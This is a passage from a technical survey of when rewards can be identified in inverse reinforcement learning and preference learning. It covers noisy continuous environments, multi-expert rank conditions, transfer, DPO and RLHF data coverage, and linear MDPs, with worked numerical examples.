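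But to recover v, we have to divide by γ times this factor. The table shows the effect of an error in the log-policy ratio that is a wave of size 0.001 and frequency k. For comparison, the last column assumes that the observer knows the reward of action 0 and makes the same error in log π(0|s).

| Frequency k | Error in v if the reward ignores actions | Error in v if the reward of action 0 is known |
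|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0019 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 0.0049 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | about 250 | 0.0010 |
| 6 | about 260,000 | 0.0010 |

If statistical errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, reducing the error at frequency 5 from 250 to 0.1 takes about six million times as much data. The values in the last column never exceed the general limit of 0.01, and only a constant error reaches it.

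The difference comes from whether v itself appears in the equations. When the reward for a₀ is known, the equation contains v minus a discounted average of v, so every wave in v appears in the data at a tenth of its size or more, and some at nearly full size. Subtracting one action's equation from another's cancels the v term and leaves only averages of v, from which the noise has removed the fine detail.

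Two discount factors have the same problem. Comparing the two policies across actions gives

λ log[π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)] − λ log[π(a₀|s)/π̃(a₀|s)] = ((P_a − P_{a₀})(γv − γ̃ṽ))(s),

which contains the same operator. Recovering v then also requires division by γ − γ̃. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.001 in the left side at frequency 5 becomes an error of about 560 in v. If the second discount factor were 0.89, it would be about 22,000.

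Any noise with a continuous density causes this loss, and Gaussian noise makes it especially fast. As a wave on the circle oscillates faster, its average under a fixed continuous density tends to zero, uniformly over starting states. So with finitely many actions, no constant bounds the error in v. This also holds for two environments that both have such noise. The error in v causes an error in the reward too, because a shaping term is always at least 1 − γ times as large as its potential.

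The problem does not arise if the action is the next position and the agent always gets there. Then (P_a v)(s) = v(a), and the log-policy ratio gives γ(v(a) − v(a₀)) directly, so an error of 0.001 becomes at most about 0.0011. Reducing the noise also helps. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the error at frequency 5 falls from 250 to about 0.001, although it becomes large again at frequencies around 50. An experimenter who can choose the environment should therefore choose one where actions have precise effects.

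Prior knowledge can limit the error, but it doesn't supply the missing information. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a wave of frequency 5 in the log-policy ratio can be no larger than about 0.00005. An observer who measures 0.001 can conclude that this is an estimation error, or that the reward depends on the action after all, but still learns almost nothing about the frequency-5 part of v.

Even if we know that v is smooth, our estimate of it improves only slowly as the data become more accurate. Suppose we know that the part of v at frequency k is at most C/k for some constant C. Recovering twice as many frequencies would halve the largest possible missing part, but the error in the data would have to fall from ε to roughly ε⁴, for example from 0.001 to 10⁻¹².

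### Rank checks with several experts

For finite environments, Rolland and colleagues reduce the two-environment condition to a matrix rank test. They put the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side for each action, stack the results, and prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank was the required 35 in all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions. The matrix also had the required rank in a 100-state grid where the two environments differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square.

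A rank calculation is all or nothing, and estimated transition matrices are never exact. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin. If each estimated matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the largest factor by which the difference can stretch a vector, the rank condition holds for the true matrices whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

ε√(2|A|) max(γ, γ̃).

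Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks different directions. The smallest true singular value is always zero here because of the constants. Cao and colleagues remark that the error in the reward depends mainly on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second-smallest.

The Gaussian circle shows that a matrix can have the correct rank and still require impractically accurate transition estimates. With the circle approximated by 11 equally spaced points and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix has the required rank of 21, but its second-smallest singular value is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The margin then requires transition matrices accurate to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would take more than 10¹⁵ samples by Rolland and colleagues' sampling bound. A finer grid makes the problem worse because it includes higher frequencies. On a continuous problem, one should compute the singular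 values on several grids and check whether the second-smallest levels off or keeps shrinking.

Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present one, like the weather. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts, even in different environments. For example, a bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so nobody can infer it from behaviour. This argument doesn't depend on finiteness, so it also applies to any bounded function of a continuous exogenous variable.

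Their economic example has a firm that chooses how much to invest, with its capital and an exogenous productivity level as the state. Both variables are continuous, and Rolland and colleagues divide each into 20 values. For two environments with different productivity shocks, the rank is 552 where identification requires 799. They attribute the failure to the exogenous variable, but a variable with 20 values accounts for only 19 of the 247 missing dimensions, so most of the loss must have another cause. (Describing the reward with three known features makes it identifiable, an approach that belongs to the treatment of very large state spaces.)

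### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer who only wants to predict the agent's behavior in another environment may not need the exact reward. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that leave the agent's behavior the same, the shaping terms w − γP_a w with w bounded. An observer of two environments can't detect a change that belongs to both sets. Such a change leaves behavior in a third environment the same exactly when it belongs to that environment's set too.

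Rolland and colleagues prove this for finite environments as an equation between ranks. The same result stated in terms of sets holds for bounded rewards on any space, because the formula for r also holds there.

In one test by Rolland and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid while an exogenous wind pushes it. The reward is never identifiable, but rewards learned from four experts with different wind distributions gave the correct policy under a new distribution. Adding more experts did not reduce the ambiguity further. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is linked to how many wind directions there are.

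Predicting behaviour in every nearby environment is a much stronger requirement. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study finite environments in which the agent must keep expected costs below given limits. They prove that a learned reward must equal the true reward up to a constant to give the right behaviour for all transition probabilities close to the observed ones and for all cost limits.

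Without cost limits, the same conclusion holds for bounded rewards on any space with at least two actions. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ by a shaping term with potential function w. Suppose also that we change one action a so that with a small probability it sends the agent to a fixed state x, and keep another action a₀ unchanged. If the two rewards still produce the same policy, they must also differ by a shaping term in the new environment. The equation for a₀ is unchanged and has only one bounded solution, so the new shaping term must use the same w. The equation for a then gives w(x) = (P_a w)(s) for every s. If this holds for every choice of x, w is constant.

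How much harm a non-constant w does depends on the size of the change. In a new environment with transition operators P̃_a,

w − γP_a w = (w − γP̃_a w) + γ(P̃_a − P_a)w.

The first bracket is harmless shaping. The remaining term is at most γη times the range of w, where η is the largest amount of probability that shifts from some next states to others. An error of size e in a reward reduces the return by at most 2e/(1 − γ). If w has a range of 10, as in the earlier waiting and jumping example, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the remaining term is at most 0.09 and the loss in return is at most 1.8.

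The same decomposition shows that the reward learned on the unstable circle is reliable in environments at least as noisy as the one it came from, even with an error of 250 cos 5s in v. In any new environment that shifts the agent differently but keeps the Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the noise again averages the error away, and the leftover term is below 0.002. If the standard deviation drops to 0.1, the averaging mostly stops, and an agent trained on the learned reward will pursue false peaks 250 high.

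Cost limits add another ambiguity. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2. Without a limit, it would choose the better action 88% of the time, but it is allowed to do so at most 75% of the time, so it chooses that action exactly 75% of the time. An observer who ignores the limit infers a gap in value of log 3, about 1.1, while one who knows about it learns only that the gap is at least that large.

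*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a graded measure of how well rewards transfer. It uses principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. The first principal angle between two transition laws is always zero, and all the angles are small when the laws are close. When a reward is learned from two experts, the second angle between their transition laws controls the transfer error, and a larger angle means the reward works better in a new environment.

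This measure gives no guarantee on a continuum with smoothing noise. On the circle, the shaping term for a high-frequency wave is almost the wave itself in both environments, because the noise averages the wave to nearly zero. The two environments' sets of invisible changes therefore contain directions arbitrarily close to each other, even when the sets share only the constants.

### Choosing the environments

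*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer design the environments, which so far have been given. The agent is exactly optimal, there are d states, and the reward depends only on the state. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states in which it can stay forever, and keeps comparing the preferred states until only the best remains. A second series of comparisons finds the worst. For each other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

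One environment can contain many such choices, so the number of environments needed to recover the reward to accuracy ε grows only like log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The reward is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant.

If the reward changes at a limited rate, we could apply the method to a continuum by using a grid. The number of grid points is exponential in the dimension, so its logarithm grows only in proportion to the dimension. But each experiment assumes that the observer sees the agent's choice at every grid point, which hides most of the effort because there are exponentially many choices to observe. Each experiment also assumes that the environment can hold the agent exactly in place, which is impossible when movement is noisy.

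Few experimenters have that much control. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose environments from a fixed list and ask an entropy-regularised expert for demonstrations in each. The learner first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

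Once this rough estimate is good enough, the worst loss over the list falls in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors, and the rate does not depend on the length of the list. In an environment outside the list, any part of the reward that matters there but cannot be detected in any listed environment adds an error that more demonstrations cannot reduce.

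In tests with 49-state mazes, a version that skipped the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as simple rotation through the 100 mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

Villin and colleagues restrict their theory to finite environments, rewards that are linear in known features, and a finite list. The results above by Rolland and colleagues, Amin and Singh, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume finitely many states and actions. For a single environment, GenPQR's recent error bounds do cover continuous states, because its normalisation, like a known reward for one action, keeps v itself in the equation.

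The guarantee of Villin and colleagues applies only once the demonstrations contain enough information about every identifiable direction of the reward. On the Gaussian circle, if cos 5s is one of the features, each step of a demonstration provides information of order 10⁻¹² about its weight. Extending the guarantee to several noisy continuous environments would therefore require changing it to ignore directions that no environment of interest can reveal or use.

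## Inferring rewards from comparisons, including comparisons of language-model outputs

The unstable cases in the previous section arose because noise in the environment blurs fine differences in value before they can affect the agent's choices. A judge who compares two finished trajectories sees where the noise sent the agent, so this problem disappears. But the comparisons may not link all the trajectories to one another.

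### From choice probabilities to gaps in return

If a judge follows the logistic model from the first section, also called the Bradley–Terry model, and prefers ζ₂ to ζ₁ with probability p, the gap in return is

G(ζ₂) − G(ζ₁) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

With β = 1, a judge who picks ζ₂ 73% of the time reveals a gap of 1, and one who picks it 95% of the time reveals a gap of 3. If β is unknown, the frequencies determine all gaps up to a common positive factor. We can infer the sizes of the gaps because the judge makes mistakes, since without them p would be 1 for every positive gap.

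The sizes of the gaps depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. Suppose a judge prefers the better trajectory 90% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another. The second gap is 2.09 times the first under the logistic model, but 1.82 times with normally distributed errors.

Large gaps are also hard to measure. An error of 0.001 in p changes the inferred gap by 0.004 when the gap is near 0, and by about 0.15 when it is near 5. At a gap of 10 the judge errs about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the same error in p leaves no upper limit on the gap. Identification is therefore stable only if the returns have a known bound.

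Exact ties are common on a continuum, so a judge who never errs can reveal more there than in many finite environments. Suppose there is one state, the reward varies continuously with the action, and the judge compares two-step pieces. Raising the second reward by h and lowering the first by γh leaves the return unchanged, so the original and altered pieces tie. Any other continuous reward that gives the same answers must be an increasing function φ of the true one, and it must preserve these ties for all starting values of the two rewards. φ must therefore rise by the same amount over all intervals of equal length, which makes it a straight line and leaves only a scale and an added constant unknown. This argument requires the judge to recognise exact ties, which no real judge can do.

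### Trajectories that nobody compares

If there are finitely many trajectories, an observer can assume that judges compare every pair many times, but with a continuum, the data determine reward gaps only for the kinds of pairs that judges see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the logistic model is right, fitting it to unlimited data recovers the choice probabilities for almost every compared pair.

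Suppose a courier can take the river road or the town road, at any speed x between 0 and 1. The true return is 5 − x by the river and 2x through town. If judges only compare trips on the same road, a return of 2x + 4 through town fits their answers equally well. The true best trip is by the river at speed 0, with a return of 5, but under the alternative it is through town at speed 1, with a return of 6. Same-road comparisons leave an unknown constant in each road's return, and collecting more of them will not determine the difference between the two constants. Repeatedly comparing one trip from each road would determine it. For example, at speed 1 the true returns are 4 by the river and 2 through town, so judges would pick the river trip 88% of the time.

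This example assumes that the rewards on the two roads are unrelated. If trips share steps, or the reward is a weighted sum of features that appear on both roads, comparisons on one road can determine rewards on the other.

More generally, we can label each trajectory with a number x. The table shows how many constants remain free when judges compare independently drawn trajectories within certain groups.

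| Groups within which judges compare | Return is any measurable function | Return is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | One | One |
| 0 to 0.6, and 0.4 to 1 | One | One |
| 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 1 | Two | One |
| 0 to 0.4, and 0.6 to 1, with nothing in between | Two | Two |

Within a group, the differences in return between each trajectory and one typical trajectory determine all the returns up to a constant. If two groups overlap with positive probability, their returns must agree on the overlap, so their constants agree too. If the groups only touch at a point, a measurable return can jump there, and we need continuity to rule this out. Continuity doesn't help if there is a gap between the groups, say from x = 0.4 to x = 0.6. But if the return changes by at most L per unit of x, the returns at the two ends of the gap differ by at most 0.2L, which limits the error. Continuity also extends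 the result from almost every compared pair to every pair in the region that the data cover.

How accurately a finite sample determines the returns depends on how strongly the comparisons link the trajectories. Pukdee and colleagues measure the strength of these links with a connectivity degree. For two candidate return functions f and g, they take the mean squared difference between the return gaps that f and g assign to the compared pairs, and divide it by the variance of f − g over the trajectories on which the learned function will be used. The connectivity degree is the smallest such ratio over all choices of f and g. Their bound on the squared error in the gaps is proportional to the inverse of this degree.

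If judges compare independently drawn trajectories, and the learned function will be used on the distribution they were drawn from, the ratio is 2 for every f and g, however fast f − g oscillates. If the courier takes each road half the time and only 1% of comparisons are between trajectories on different roads, the connectivity degree is at most 0.04, which makes the bound at least 50 times worse than with independent pairs. Comparing only similar trajectories is about as bad. For example, when x is uniform between 0 and 1 and judges only see pairs within 0.1 of each other, the connectivity degree is at most about 0.03.

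We still have to split returns into rewards for individual steps. The finite theorem of Skalse and colleagues for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories carries over to bounded rewards if the trajectories come from one policy and judges see independently drawn pairs. If a change h to the reward adds the same total to almost every trajectory, the discounted total of h still to come must be a function of the current state, because the future doesn't depend on the past given that state. Calling this function −Φ gives h = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for almost every step. Φ is bounded because h is, so the vanishing-tail condition holds.

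In practice, judges often compare short pieces of equal length, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the difference between their total rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compensates for this by adding 50 pairs with synthetic labels to each data set.

When nobody can collect the missing comparisons, a learner can keep the whole feasible set of rewards and check whether the differences among them matter for the intended use. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust method along these lines for both demonstrations and comparisons.

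### Text generation as a decision process

Comparisons are now most commonly used to train language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Rewards are usually not discounted, so γ = 1.

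With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible complete outputs. This set is finite, so the finite theorems apply, but a million comparisons include at most two million of these outputs.

Judges usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt. Even if they compared every such pair, the data would determine each answer's total reward only up to a function of the prompt, and would not determine how that total is divided among tokens. For example, token rewards of (0, 0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) give a three-token answer the same total. The difference is potential shaping with Φ equal to 0 at the prompt, 0.3 after one token, 0.6 after two and 0 at the end.

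The same construction works for any two token rewards whose totals differ only by a function of the prompt. Each state has exactly one path leading to it, so we can define Φ(s) as the value of Φ at the prompt plus the sum of the reward differences along that path. We choose the value at the prompt so that Φ is zero at the end of every answer. This requirement replaces the vanishing-tail condition, because there is no discount factor to shrink the potential as the text grows.

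Rafailov and colleagues define two rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(s') − Φ(s) for some Φ, but the definition as printed doesn't restrict Φ at the end of an answer. Without that condition, every pair of rewards would be equivalent, as on the one-way walk described earlier. Their theorem about these classes assumes that the value function is zero at the end, which fixes the problem.

Some changes to token rewards still affect comparisons. For example, adding 0.01 to every token's reward gives an answer with 100 extra tokens an advantage of 1.

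### Reward classes in preference optimisation

The idea of grouping rewards in this way came into language-model training with Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the usual two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x and then trains the model to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

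Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is now the weight of a penalty for departing from it. The optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels out of the logistic model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore fits π to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

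Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when r(x,y) − r'(x,y) depends only on x. Equivalent rewards give the same comparison probabilities and the same optimal policy, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the choice among answers to a given prompt. It would matter when deciding which of several prompts deserves more effort, because the data don't put rewards for different prompts on a common scale. Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), which DPO learns.

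At the level of tokens, the 2024 paper shows that

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s),

so DPO again selects one reward from a shaping class. Under this reward, a token earns credit when it improves the prospects for the rest of the answer. For example, suppose answers have two tokens, each A or B, the reference model picks both at random, and β = 1. Answers that start with B earn 2 at the end and the others earn 0. The value at the prompt is log((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43. DPO's reward is therefore 0.57 for starting with B, −1.43 for starting with A, and 0 for the second token, even though the original reward arrives only at the end.

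Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a summarisation model with 2.8 billion parameters. In one summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. Both errors stood out in the token rewards, although the training data had only one verdict for each pair of summaries. This evidence comes from a few examples and does not show that judges assign rewards to tokens in this way, because a reward given entirely at the last token would explain their verdicts equally well.

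The formulas still make sense if the output is continuous, such as an image. The sum in Z(x) becomes an integral, which must be finite, and π_ref supplies the reference measure that continuous actions require. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues warn that their token-level results don't hold in general for continuous spaces, but they extend the results to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in a fixed number of steps. They prove this by working backwards from the last step, where the value is zero. Bounded rewards are enough to make the integrals finite.

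### Which answers the data must cover

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the logistic model and DPO can identify only differences in reward, and only on the part of the answer space that the comparisons cover. Restricting the class of rewards can extend this coverage. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, a weight learned from one set of answers also applies to answers nobody has judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons then identify only the combinations of weights that affect reward differences. They can't identify the weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt.

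*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents a theorem that a DPO training step leaves the probability of a high-reward answer unchanged if the answer is outside the support of the data. The data do provide no direct training signal for such an answer, but the theorem cannot hold in general for a neural network, because the probabilities of its answers depend on shared parameters. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observe that DPO can lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Since probabilities sum to 1, other answers must then become more likely, including some that no judge has seen.

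One common requirement, global coverage, is that no policy under consideration makes any answer more than C times as likely as π_ref does. If one of those policies always gives a particular 1,000-token answer, and each of its tokens has probability one half under π_ref, then C must be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. However, because of the penalty in RLHF, the optimal policy raises no answer's probability by a factor of more than exp(R/β) if rewards for a prompt differ by at most R. With R = 1, this limit is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1. It doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, so it also holds for continuous outputs.

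Other conditions apply to pairs of policies or answers. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines a coefficient that measures how well the data cover a pair of policies, one for each answer in a comparison. It proves that the number of comparisons needed for accuracy ε grows only like 1/ε for a fixed data set and a general preference model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) separates two requirements for DPO: the candidate answers must differ in informative ways, and the sampling design must choose informative pairs often enough.

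Even global coverage is not enough if the model is too simple, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows with an example in which judges follow the logistic model exactly and data are unlimited. For a similar example, suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have true rewards 0, −1 and 2, but the model can only assign them 0, θ and 2θ. If judges see all three pairs equally often, the best fit is θ ≈ 0.74, and the long answer correctly gets the highest reward. If 98% of the comparisons are between the short and medium answers, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%, the best fit is θ ≈ −0.89, and the long answer gets the lowest reward.

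Pukdee and colleagues test the effect of coverage on real data. They train linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets, using features from an 8-billion-parameter language model. They then measure how often each model orders test pairs the same way as a stronger reward model. The test pairs come from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following data set.

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
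|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two data sets with many safety-related comparisons have low connectivity to the test pairs and do worst. But connectivity alone does not predict how the four data sets rank, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. Four data sets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences.

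### When the logistic model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if no reward explains the choice probabilities, the fitted model approaches the closest logistic model, measured by average KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often judges compare it. In a synthetic test, they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the logistic model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong, even though the learned reward kept approaching the best-fitting one.

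How often each pair is compared can determine which answer gets the highest fitted reward. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are equal. If the judges' preferences stay the same but 80% of comparisons are between A and B, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs, A's fitted reward is about 0.56 higher than B's, and C's is halfway between them.

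A logistic model is guaranteed to fit if the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently from two separate sources. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward is then the log of the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two sources, log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)), up to a function of the prompt. The formula also works with densities. But this reward describes the sources and may have little to do with quality. If 60% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones contain an apology, and the answers are otherwise alike, an apology raises the reward by log 6, or about 1.8. When someone edits a rejected answer to produce the preferred one, the two are not independent, so the logistic model may not fit.

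People may also disagree more about some answers than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a mean reward r and a spread s, with normally distributed noise, and proves that comparisons alone don't determine r and s. For example, adding a constant to all the means doesn't change any comparison. Both functions can be identified by also asking people about single answers and estimating how often each answer exceeds two fixed thresholds. If an answer exceeds 0 in 84% of judgements and 1 in 50%, then r/s = 1 and (r − 1)/s = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. The thresholds fix the zero and the unit of the scale, so rewards are on the same scale even across separate prompts, or groups of answers that nobody has compared with each other. As with comparisons, the result holds only for answers that the data cover.

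Pooling judges' comparisons can hide their disagreement completely. Suppose half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise data cannot identify such types of judge, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. In this example, only two of the six possible orders would appear in the rankings.

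More response options do not always make fitting easier. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that, for comparisons with four possible outcomes, the likelihood is non-convex under every model that meets the paper's requirements, so an optimiser can stop at a solution that is only a local optimum.

It is less clear how much extra data a learner needs when its model is wrong. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), any deviation δ from the logistic model, however small, raises the number of comparisons needed for n items from order n log n to order n²/δ². This is hard to accept for approximate ranking, because n²/δ² grows without limit as δ shrinks, while a learner could ignore a deviation much smaller than the accuracy it needs.

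Some errors in the model do little harm. Judges may assess a piece of trajectory by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by the reward it collects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* recounts a 2024 result that fitting the usual model to such judgements recovers a reward equivalent to the optimal advantage function,

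Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γ(P_aV)(s) − V(s).

This is the true reward plus an averaged shaping term, which is harmless unless the transition probabilities change. In text generation they never change, because appending a token always has the same effect.

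## Working with state spaces too large to enumerate

The finite theorems still hold when each state is an image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, but they assume that the policy is known in every state. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ such states, and a billion demonstrations of a thousand steps each visit at most 10¹² of them.

Some rewards can't be told apart even with unlimited data. In a very large environment, an observer also can't distinguish rewards that imply different behavior only in states where the agent hasn't been observed. More data would distinguish these in principle, but how much more depends on how the unobserved states are related to the observed ones.

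### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP the connection is a known list of d features, φ(s,a) = (φ₁(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a)). Lazzati and colleagues study the version with a finite horizon of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1. At each step the reward is θ·φ(s,a) for an unknown list of weights θ. The probability that the next state lies in a set B is φ(s,a)·μ(B), where μ is an unknown list of d signed measures. The state space may be continuous.

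The expected value of any function V of the next state is then φ(s,a)·∫V dμ, which is again a weighted sum of the features. Every policy's Q-function is therefore a weighted sum of the features, so d numbers describe it at each step, however many states there are.

Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the linear MDP assumption is too strong for many real problems. It requires every next-state distribution to be a combination of the same d measures. If a robot arm can move without noise to infinitely many positions, no finite list of features is enough. Adding normal noise doesn't change this, because normal distributions with different centres are linearly independent. The system s' = s + a + noise from earlier sections is therefore not a linear MDP, although similar systems can come very close. On the circle with normal noise of standard deviation 1, a constant and the sines and cosines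 of s + a up to frequency 5 reproduce all transition probabilities to within 10⁻⁷.

### Why the feasible set is hard to learn

In a linear MDP, the feasible set consists of the rewards that are linear in the features and make the expert optimal. At each step, there must be a single weight vector w for which the expert's action maximizes w·φ(s,a) in almost every state the expert visits.

Assuming that the reward is linear in known features can be very restrictive. Suppose there is one step, two states and two actions, and the expert takes a₁ in both states. If the only feature is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in both states, any non-negative weight fits the expert's behavior. If the feature's values are swapped in the second state, the first state requires a weight of at least zero and the second a weight of at most zero. The only feasible reward is then zero everywhere, which makes both actions equally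 good and so doesn't explain why the expert chose a₁.

The feasible set collapses to zero in this way unless the differences between the expert's features and those of the alternatives in the same state all lie on one side of some hyperplane through zero. Lazzati and colleagues give a different condition in Proposition 3.1, that the set collapses whenever no hyperplane separates the features of all the expert's actions from the features of all other actions, at any step. This is not quite right, because it pools features from different states, while optimality only compares actions within a state. Suppose the expert's action has feature 0.5 against 0.4 in one state, and 0.3 against 0.2 in another. No threshold separates 0.5 and 0.3 from 0.4 and 0.2, yet every positive weight makes the expert optimal.

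Theorem 3.2 of the same paper shows that the number of questions needed to learn the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states S, even if the learner can ask what the expert does in any state it likes. The proof uses a one-step problem with S equally likely states and a feature that is 1 for action a₁ and 0 for action a₂. Every θ ≥ 0 is feasible if the expert always takes a₁, but only θ = 0 is feasible if it takes a₂ in just one state. The learner therefore has to find the exceptional state or establish that there is none, and to err at most 10% of the time it must check at least 80% of the states.

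On a continuum, a single exceptional point has probability zero, so it does no harm. But an exceptional interval of any positive length collapses the set, so no fixed number of questions is enough for every length.

Smooth features don't help, since the features in this example are the same in every state. Lazzati and colleagues instead assume that the features of the expert's chosen action change by at most L per unit of distance between states, and that any two distinct feature vectors in a state are more than Δ apart. They show that the learner can then work out the whole policy from a grid that has a point within Δ/(2L) of every state. In a ten-dimensional unit cube with Δ = 0.5, measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, the grid needs 1,024 points for L = 1 and 10 billion for L = 5.

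The example behind Theorem 3.2 is rather special because its expert takes a₂ in one state and a₁ elsewhere, which is optimal only if the expert has no preferences and happens to break ties this way. Requiring a margin between the best action and the others, as Dexter and colleagues do, would exclude it. Taking a₂ in that one state also hardly affects the expert's return, lowering it by one millionth when there are a million states and θ = 1.

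*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the theorem to experts whose loss of return lies in a known range. The proof shows only that the two experts' feasible sets differ, and the difference may be tiny. If the expert may lose up to 0.1 and there are a million states, the feasible weights run from −0.1 to 1 for the expert that always takes a₁, and from −0.1000001 to 1 for the one with an exception. A learner that tolerates an error of 0.001 in the weights doesn't need to find the exception in this example.

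### Scoring one reward at a time

Since tiny changes in behaviour can flip the feasible set, Lazzati and colleagues replace the question of whether a reward is feasible with a score. For a candidate reward r, let J*(r) be the highest achievable expected return and J_E(r) the expert's. The score is

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r).

Rewards with lower scores are more compatible with the demonstrations, and the feasible rewards are exactly those with a score of zero. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of an expert who chooses a muffin over cake and soup.

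| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

None of the three candidates is feasible, but the score shows that the first is nearly compatible with the expert's choice and the second is not. The score is also stable in the example behind Theorem 3.2. For θ = 1, it is 0 if the expert always takes a₁ and 1/S if the expert takes a₁ in all states but one, so missing the exception changes the score very little.

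Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, decides whether a candidate's score is below a chosen threshold:

1. Explore the environment without any particular reward in mind, and record the trajectories.
2. Average the returns of the expert's demonstrations under the candidate reward.
3. Use the exploration data to estimate the highest achievable return under that reward.
4. Subtract, and accept the candidate if the difference is at most the threshold.

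In a linear MDP with a single starting state, the estimated scores of all candidate rewards are within ε of the true ones at the same time, with probability at least 1 − δ, given

- of order H³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert demonstrations, and
- of order H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes,

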